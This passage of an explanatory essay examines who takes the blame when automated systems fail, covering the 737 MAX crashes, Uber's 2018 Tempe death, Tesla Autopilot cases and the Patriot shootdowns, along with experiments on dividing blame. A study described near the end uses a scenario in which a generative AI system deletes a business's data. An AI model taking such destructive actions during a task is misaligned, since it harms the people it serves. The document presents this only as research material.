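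MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the air. If the sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, the software could push the nose down for almost ten seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on his control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after he released them. He could disable it completely with two cut-out switches, but only if he realised he needed them.

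Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual. The company wanted pilots of earlier 737s to qualify for the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots did need it. Internal messages that Boeing released in 2020 show an employee ridiculing the Indonesian airline Lion Air for considering simulator training in 2017.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The captain countered the software more than 20 times before handing over to his first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough. The plane dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They used the cut-out switches and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

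Boeing reminded airlines of the existing procedure and, a few days later, told them about MCAS. In a public statement that November, it pointed out that the earlier crew had used the switches. In December, the FAA estimated that without a software fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. According to the US House transportation committee, the FAA assumed in this estimate that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

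The next crash was that of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, on 10 March 2019, with 157 people on board. The pilots had used the cut-out switches, as Boeing had advised, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back with the manual wheel. They restored electrical power to the tail, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said in April that in some cases the crews had not completely followed the procedures. In May, Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. That September, the journalist William Langewiesche argued in the *New York Times Magazine* that poor airmanship was the main explanation. He had also written one of the accounts of Flight 447 that Elish relied on.

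Indonesian investigators reported in October 2019 that nine factors had contributed to the Lion Air crash. These included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, the missing information about MCAS, a wrongly calibrated sensor and poor coordination between the two pilots. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report in 2022. The American investigators and the BEA agreed that MCAS had played a central part but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. The Americans thought the pilots could have recovered by following existing procedures.

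Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Unlike him, the airline crews were dealing with several alarms in real aircraft. Boeing's assumption had the same weakness as the classification of iced probes on the A330, but Boeing also had direct evidence against it.

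The Lion Air pilots clearly meet the condition about limited control, because they had the switches but had not been told about the software that made the switches necessary. The Ethiopian pilots knew more, so a critic can reasonably hold them more responsible, particularly for flying too fast. But the FAA had assumed that some crews would fail, so any lapse by the Ethiopian pilots was as foreseeable as the Volvo drivers' lapses.

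Blame did not stay on the crews, and the technology's reputation suffered. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing dismissed Muilenburg. The modified MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once each time they show a steep angle, and cannot overpower the pilot. As with the Therac-25, people could identify a specific fault, which helped shift blame away from the operators. The second crash probably helped too. People could attribute one accident to an unlucky or badly run airline, but this was much harder after a different airline's crew met the same software fault less than five months later.

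Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, was the only individual to face criminal charges. He had asked the FAA to leave the MCAS software out of the manual. Prosecutors alleged that he then learned the software could operate in a much wider range of conditions and concealed this from the agency. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. He neither operated nor supervised the aircraft, so he fits the ordinary idea of a scapegoat better than Elish's moral crumple zone.

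Boeing itself avoided a conviction. In January 2021, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, in return for deferred prosecution. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. Prosecutors next negotiated a settlement without a guilty plea, worth about $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and safety spending. O'Connor dismissed the case at their request in November 2025, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest.

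## Who was blamed for the 2018 Uber self-driving death?

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car's human supervisor survived, and prosecutors charged her but not the company. In the airliner crashes, the crews died and prosecutors mostly pursued companies.

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road just before ten at night. The car that hit her was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat alone at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the system with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

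### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
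| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
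| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; begins a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |
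| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before it registered an emergency. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the classification, so each time it relabelled Herzberg, it treated her as a new object. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movements of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

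Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software gave no signal when the delay began. If braking within Uber's limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber limited braking to about 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity), although the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road.

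The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to help because drivers need far longer than that to take over. If Vasquez's job had been to respond to alerts, she would have had control in name only, but her job was to watch the road.

### The case against Vasquez

A camera facing the driver recorded where she looked. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

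Tempe police obtained records from the streaming service Hulu. According to Sperling (2018) in *Fortune*, the safety driver's account had played the talent show *The Voice* for about 42 minutes and stopped at 9:59 p.m., around the time of the crash. Police also noted that she seemed to smirk or laugh at times while looking down.

According to NTSB records, the operator's phone began streaming a show at 9:16, about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The timing counts against her because the show started before a long, dull drive could have worn down her attention. She may still have grown complacent over many earlier shifts, since she had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

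She also knew that Uber banned phone use at the wheel, a rule it covered in training. A poster in Uber's garage showed a driver staring at a phone with the words "It Can Wait", according to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a reprint of Lauren Smiley's 2022 WIRED feature. Uber's three-week training course included exercises with motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

The operator's first account did not fit the evidence. She told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Video from before the drive showed her taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the console.

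The police concluded that the crash would not have happened if the backup driver had been watching the road, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018). They reasoned that braking would have given Herzberg time to walk clear. They estimated that 85% of motorists could have seen her from 143 feet, Phoenix New Times reported. Braking would have given her another 0.57 seconds, enough to walk 2.64 feet, and she needed 2.1 feet to get past the car. A margin of about six inches is rather weak evidence that the crash was "avoidable".

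The NTSB's case is stronger. The agency calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The lower figure assumes that the operator would not have seen her until the car came out of a curve, 243 feet away. That figure may be too low, because the NTSB seems to have compared the time needed to stop with the time the car would take to reach her at full speed, and a braking car covers less ground in the same time. From 44 mph, braking at 0.92 g, the Volvo could stop in about 70 feet, which would have left the operator about 2.7 seconds to react after the curve.

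This is close to the average take-over time in Zhang and colleagues' review, but many of the drivers in those studies were busy with something else when they had to take over. Someone already watching the road with a foot over the brake should usually have been faster. She also did not need to stop completely, since slowing the car would have given Herzberg more time to cross.

A police lighting study reported by Phoenix New Times (2019) showed that the street was bright enough to see Herzberg well before impact, although the dashcam video available online makes the road look almost black. In a test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, though the officer presumably knew where to look.

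The human-factors expert Marc Green objects in *Death By Uber 1* that the police used reaction times for ordinary drivers, although people supervising automation respond more slowly. The objection is strong against the police estimate, which had a margin of only six inches, but weaker against the NTSB's, which leaves more room for a slow response.

### Her reply

Vasquez's lawyers later gave a different account, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. Green adds that operators used the program to communicate with managers, and that Vasquez said she was only listening to the show.

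If this account is true, she was looking away partly because of her work, and Uber gave its operators contradictory instructions by banning phones while expecting them to follow messages. But the account contradicts what she first told the NTSB about where both phones were.

The evidence against her account is strong but indirect. The bottom of the console was out of the camera's view, so no recording shows which screen she was looking at. The NTSB inferred that she was looking at her personal phone, based on the streaming records, the direction of her gaze and the fact that she had put the phone there before setting off. Even if her account is true, she was looking away from the road for long periods, though reading work messages would be easier to excuse than watching television.

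Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. He told the court that a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

### What Uber and Arizona controlled

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber designed its self-driving system to switch both off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's system incompatible with Uber's, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

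Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British firm Thatcham Research also tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

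Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while another sat beside them and logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one operator with a simplified tablet. This change let Uber put more cars on the road. Vasquez had started training as the second operator and switched to working alone on 25 October. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

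A second person could have spotted Herzberg, and might also have discouraged Vasquez from looking at a phone for a third of the drive. A few days before the crash, according to Green, who cites Smiley's article, at least one Uber supervisor urged the company to bring back the second operator after cars with one occupant had often returned damaged.

Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, so it could have discovered what they were doing. Managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while driving.

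These 18 cases are the closest thing to a test of how other people behaved in Vasquez's job. They show that Uber knew about the problem, but they can't show how common it was, because the company kept no record of checks that found nothing wrong. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

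Uber's failure to equip its software for jaywalkers is especially hard to excuse because the company knew about the hazard. It trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks and relied on them to deal with it, and operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also its safety manager.

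Arizona did little to check any of this. Developers did not have to apply for permission to test a car with an operator inside, or explain how they would keep that operator attentive. California required a permit and specialised operator training. Federal guidance asked developers to submit safety assessments, but submission was voluntary and the regulator did not evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

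Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also removed the one-second delay and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Improvements made after an accident do not prove that a company was negligent before it, but Uber did not need hindsight to use two operators, as it had until a few months before the crash, or to review the recordings it was already making.

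### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB named as the probable cause "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the driving system, because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed three contributing failures by Uber:

- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- a lack of adequate ways to address operators' "automation complacency", meaning their tendency to monitor a reliable system less carefully

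The National Transportation Safety Board attributed all three failings to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It said that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing" also contributed to the crash.

The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. Short summaries can easily turn its report on the crash into a ranking of guilt. The podcast notes for Tech Won't Save Us' *Who's to Blame When a Self-Driving Car Kills Someone?*, for example, describe the report as placing "primary blame" on the operator and secondary blame on the others.

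In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing a predictable loss of vigilance and then naming the operator who suffered it as the probable cause. This criticism goes a little too far, since a lapse can be predictable and still cause a crash. It is harder to see why the NTSB treated her lapse as the cause and Uber's decisions only as contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but according to Volvo's simulation, the emergency braking that Uber had switched off probably would have too.

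Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the report but added a statement that spread the responsibility more evenly. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He attributed Vasquez's behaviour to automation complacency after 73 successful trips, and used the same term for Uber's decision to drop the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

### One prosecution

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office would normally have handled the case, but it had a conflict of interest because it had previously worked with Uber. It passed the decision on charges to neighbouring Yavapai County. On 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation".

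She gave no reasons beyond a "very thorough review" of the evidence. Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so she sent the case back to Maricopa County to consider other charges. She also thought the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert analyze what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Because one office cleared Uber and left the decision about Vasquez to another, the public never learned how either office had weighed Vasquez's conduct against the company's.

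Polk may have had good reasons, since a company can be careless without committing a crime, and a corporate offence can be hard to prove when several people made the relevant decisions. But the letter does not explain why those decisions fell short of a crime, and it came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture.

Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, about two and a half years after the crash. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, dates the charge to 15 September. The charge carried a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to Scripps News. Her lawyers argued in 2021 that the grand jury had not heard the full story.

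On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided which phone she had been looking at or how much Uber's decisions reduced her guilt.

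Soon after the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, Fortune (2019) reported. The settlement compensated the family without a civil trial over the company's decisions. Uber suspended Vasquez after the crash and laid her off when it closed the Tempe operation that May.

### Was Vasquez in a moral crumple zone?

Vasquez does not clearly meet the condition of limited control. She could have braked or steered at any time, she had a clear view of Herzberg, and she probably had enough time to avoid her. Her position was very different from that of the Therac-25 operator who could not see her patient, or the Lion Air pilots who had never heard of MCAS. She lost the chance to prevent the crash mainly because she looked away, which was her choice if she was watching television.

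But Uber had made that choice more likely and its consequences worse. It gave Vasquez a monotonous job, left her alone to do it, rarely checked on her and switched off the automatic braking that might have compensated for her mistake. Uber controlled the conditions of every test drive and had months to change them. It was reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible for looking away, but not to treat her as the only one who could have prevented the death.

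The NTSB divided the causes among Vasquez, Uber, Herzberg and the state, but the criminal courts dealt only with Vasquez. The Flight 447 convictions show that prosecutors can bring a case against a company even when an operator made the last mistake. However, French law is stricter with companies, and the pilots, unlike Vasquez, were not accused of watching television.

The crash also damaged the technology's reputation. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and other companies slowed their plans for robotaxis. When Uber resumed testing, it limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Arizona's rules changed less, and in November 2019 the NTSB noted that other developers could still test there as Uber had.

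## Does the nearest human always take the blame?

The nearest human does not always take the blame, and the accidents described so far cannot show how common the pattern is. Elish chose hers because they illustrate her idea. Suppose 200 automated systems fail badly and operators take undue blame in 20 cases. A book that accurately described only those 20 could leave readers thinking the pattern is normal, when it occurs in one failure out of ten.

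The operators in the best-known cases also made mistakes. The crew at Three Mile Island shut off pumps that the reactor needed, the younger copilot of Flight 447 kept pulling the nose up, and Vasquez spent a third of her drive looking down. A sceptic could argue that people blamed them for these mistakes and that automation had nothing to do with it, since people also blame drivers for crashes in ordinary cars.

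This objection is partly right, because not every blamed operator is a victim of bad design. But an operator's mistake shows only that he contributed to the accident, not how much of the outcome he controlled, and Elish's complaint is about how much of the blame the operator gets.

### What would count against the idea?

The claim that operators sometimes take more blame than they deserve is almost impossible to refute. A more interesting claim is that automation pushes blame towards the nearest human and away from the people who designed or deployed the system. Researchers could test this using every accident of one kind, such as all fatal crashes involving driver assistance over ten years. One group of assessors would rate how much control each operator had, without knowing who took the blame. Another group would record what blame, liability and sanctions followed.

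The moral crumple zone idea would be in doubt if blame closely followed the control ratings. It would also be in doubt if drivers of ordinary cars took just as large a share of the blame for similar mistakes, because automation would then not be increasing the driver's share.

There are enough accidents to begin a study. By August 2023, American regulators were examining Tesla's driver-assistance systems in connection with at least 35 crashes and 17 deaths since 2016, according to TRT World's *While Tesla driver's case ends, autopilot's ethical questions persist*. Without such a study, the best available comparison is between crashes whose court cases ended differently.

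### The driver who was convicted

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and the driver is supposed to supervise it. Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine service driver, was using it on 29 December 2019 when his Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles. The car ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

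Prosecutors charged him in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash while using a partially automated driving system. (Vasquez, whom prosecutors had charged a year earlier, was testing an experimental system for its developer.)

Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, which means he accepted conviction without admitting guilt. He faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 a judge gave him two years of probation, as Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation* reported. He also had to pay $23,000 in restitution (Fortune, 2023).

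The victims' families sued both him and Tesla, so the company's share of the blame became a question for the civil courts. Lorena Ochoa, who lost her spouse in the crash, thought both deserved harsher consequences. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told reporters that one could argue Tesla's engineers should know that people will trust such systems too much.

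### The company that shared the fault

On 25 April 2019, eight months before the Gardena crash, George McGee was driving his Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

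The evidence against McGee is about as strong as such evidence gets. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he agreed that he could have clearly seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching. At 62 mph, a car covers 1,000 feet in 11 seconds. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. He said that nothing had prevented him from acting.

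The same court order also sets out what Tesla did and did not do:

- The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake.
- The owner's manual said that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on along two-lane roads like this one.
- In three months, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", which the system issued for inattentive driving. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again.
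- Tesla recorded this misuse but did not train him or significantly restrict his use of the feature.

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial. She let the main claims go ahead, reasoning that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that she gave weight to his testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

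In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla owes only its own share of the victims' losses. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla owes him $23.1 million. It owes Benavides's estate $19.5 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Although the jury assigned McGee twice as much fault as Tesla, the verdict did not require him to pay anything because he was not a defendant.

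### Tesla's appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million.

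In September, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness.

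Tesla's case does more than shift the blame to a convenient human. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that a manufacturer cannot make a car foolproof. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake for nothing and might get hit from behind. Uber had a similar worry about false alarms when it added its one-second delay.

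These arguments are good on emergency braking but weaker on where Autopilot should work, since Tesla's own manual had already ruled out roads like this one. Even on that question, the plaintiffs' experts conceded that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that his phone might have distracted him anyway. A third of the fault seems a defensible share for Tesla on this evidence, though so might, say, 20%. The punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, not on how much of the crash it caused.

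### Why the outcomes differed

Neither driver clearly meets the condition of limited control. McGee could have braked, and nothing reported about Aziz Riad suggests he could not. The cases differ mainly in what each court could decide. A criminal court had to decide whether Aziz Riad was guilty, and any negligence by Tesla would not have made him innocent. The Florida jury could divide the fault between McGee and Tesla.

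A civil trial does not guarantee that the company will share the blame, though. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that the plaintiff in that trial was the driver, whereas *Benavides* was the first such case with a third party as the victim. It is easier to blame a drunk driver for what happened to him than to blame the woman who was the victim in *Benavides*.

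Prosecutors still charge drivers. In July 2026 they charged a Texas man with manslaughter after his Tesla, with its driver-assistance system operating, hit a house near Houston and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Daily Maverick's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* that the federal road safety regulator is also investigating.

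### Experiments on dividing blame

Experiments avoid some of the selection problem, because researchers can describe the same accident to everyone and change one detail. In the experiment closest to Elish's idea, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about cars in which a human and a machine shared the driving. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

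But Franklin and colleagues found the opposite in another set of driving situations, where people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who summarise both studies, conclude that whether people blame the human or the machine more depends on what is being compared. Both results could be true if people blame a machine driving alone more than they would blame a person, but shift some of that blame to a person who shares the driving.

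People can also judge companies more harshly than users. In a study by Lima and colleagues, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Research on real jurors has found that they hold corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. This fits the *Benavides* verdict, which made the company pay heavily even though it had the smaller share of the fault.

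Nguyen and colleagues tested how people assign blame when the machine cannot be held legally liable. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each judging two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as one in which a system deleted a business's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once.

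The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. Three participants had each given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One of them moved the AI's 15 points to the company. Another cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

When the AI was removed from the parties that could be blamed, some of its share went to the user or the victim in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed it (73%). Part of this shift is expected, because removing one party means that the others' shares have to grow. Only 26 of 95 judgements (27%) raised the user's or victim's share by more than a proportional increase. These 26 are about 7% of all the judgements in the study, since most people never blamed the AI. The moral crumple zone effect exists but is fairly small, and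 some of the extra blame fell on victims, who were not supervising anything.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied blame from the supervisor's side. They had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, but for some participants an AI system had blocked all but four, two or one. The last flight always ended in a crash.

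Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The number of options did not significantly affect how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI's developer, so supervisors without a choice did not clearly shift responsibility to the developer.

The participants judged themselves after a crash with no real consequences, so the study cannot show whom the public would blame. But its result for two options is a little worrying, because a designer could leave a supervisor one sensible button and one useless one, and she might still feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn against this kind of "pseudo-choice". In their experiment, the blocked actions were always the least suitable ones.

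### Does blame move with time?

In several accidents, the first accounts blamed the operator and later ones spread the blame. At Three Mile Island this shift took about seven months, from the accident to the Kemeny report. Indonesian investigators published their nine contributing factors a year after the Lion Air crash. In *Benavides*, the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Air France and Airbus were convicted nearly 17 years after theirs.

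Blame for a whole technology's failures can also shift. Kroll and colleagues recall that the car industry used to blame crashes on reckless drivers, until Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that manufacturers shared the responsibility.

But official inquiries can spread the blame without affecting who ends up in court. Prosecutors charged Vasquez after the NTSB had published its findings on Uber's safety culture.

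A fair test of how often blame spreads in this way would compare the coverage of many accidents after a week, a year and five years. It would include accidents that the press soon forgot, because a second account is most likely after a long inquiry, and the first one stands if nobody looks again.

People do seem willing to change their minds about blame. In an experiment cited in *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025), participants updated their judgements when they got new evidence, although they could be biased when they felt less need to justify themselves. Part of the problem may be that the evidence arrives later and reaches fewer people than the first headlines.

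Evidence that emerges late may be of little use to the operator. In December 2023, six months after Aziz Riad was sentenced, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to fix what Fortune called a "defective system" for making sure that drivers using Autopilot paid attention. The recall does not prove that this defect contributed to Riad's crash, but his lawyer could have used it to argue for a better plea deal or a lighter sentence if it had come before he pleaded no contest.

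Victims' families and later operators usually gain the most from a late correction. The families may receive money or an admission, and the operators may get better training and equipment.

### When is the pattern likely?

The cases and experiments are too few to show how often moral crumple zones form, but they give some idea of when to expect one. An operator is most exposed to blame if he made the last visible mistake and survived to face a criminal court. The risk is greater if the machine did roughly what its designers intended, because there is no broken part to blame. It is greater still if the evidence about the company is in its own files and nobody has the money or legal power to obtain it.

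The company is more likely to be blamed when someone can reproduce the malfunction, as the physicist did with the Therac-25, or when the same failure happens to different crews, as it did on the 737 MAX. It is also more likely to be blamed when the victims are outsiders who can afford to sue, and when the court can divide the fault. *Benavides* had outside victims, a jury that could divide the fault and a record of Tesla's inaction. The jury still assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee, which may well be about right given what he did.

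## Who was blamed when automated military systems failed?

In most of the best-known American cases, the armed services punished nobody, even though several conditions might seem to favour blaming the operator. The services usually investigate their own accidents and can keep the findings secret. The officers who judge an operator belong to the organisation that trained him and bought his equipment. The families in Florida took Tesla before a jury, but victims' families can rarely do the same with a military manufacturer.

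### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its radar finds targets, its software classifies them, and a small crew in a van watches the screens and can fire or hold fire. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

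Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

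The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains why a routine descent looked like an attack. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, which the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF query that all coalition aircraft used, though a transponder without power presumably could not have answered it either.

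The crew had little reason to doubt the screen. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic. The Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

The British inquiry concluded that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. The Army researcher John Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. Even a minute would have been of limited use, because the crew had nobody to ask and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire.

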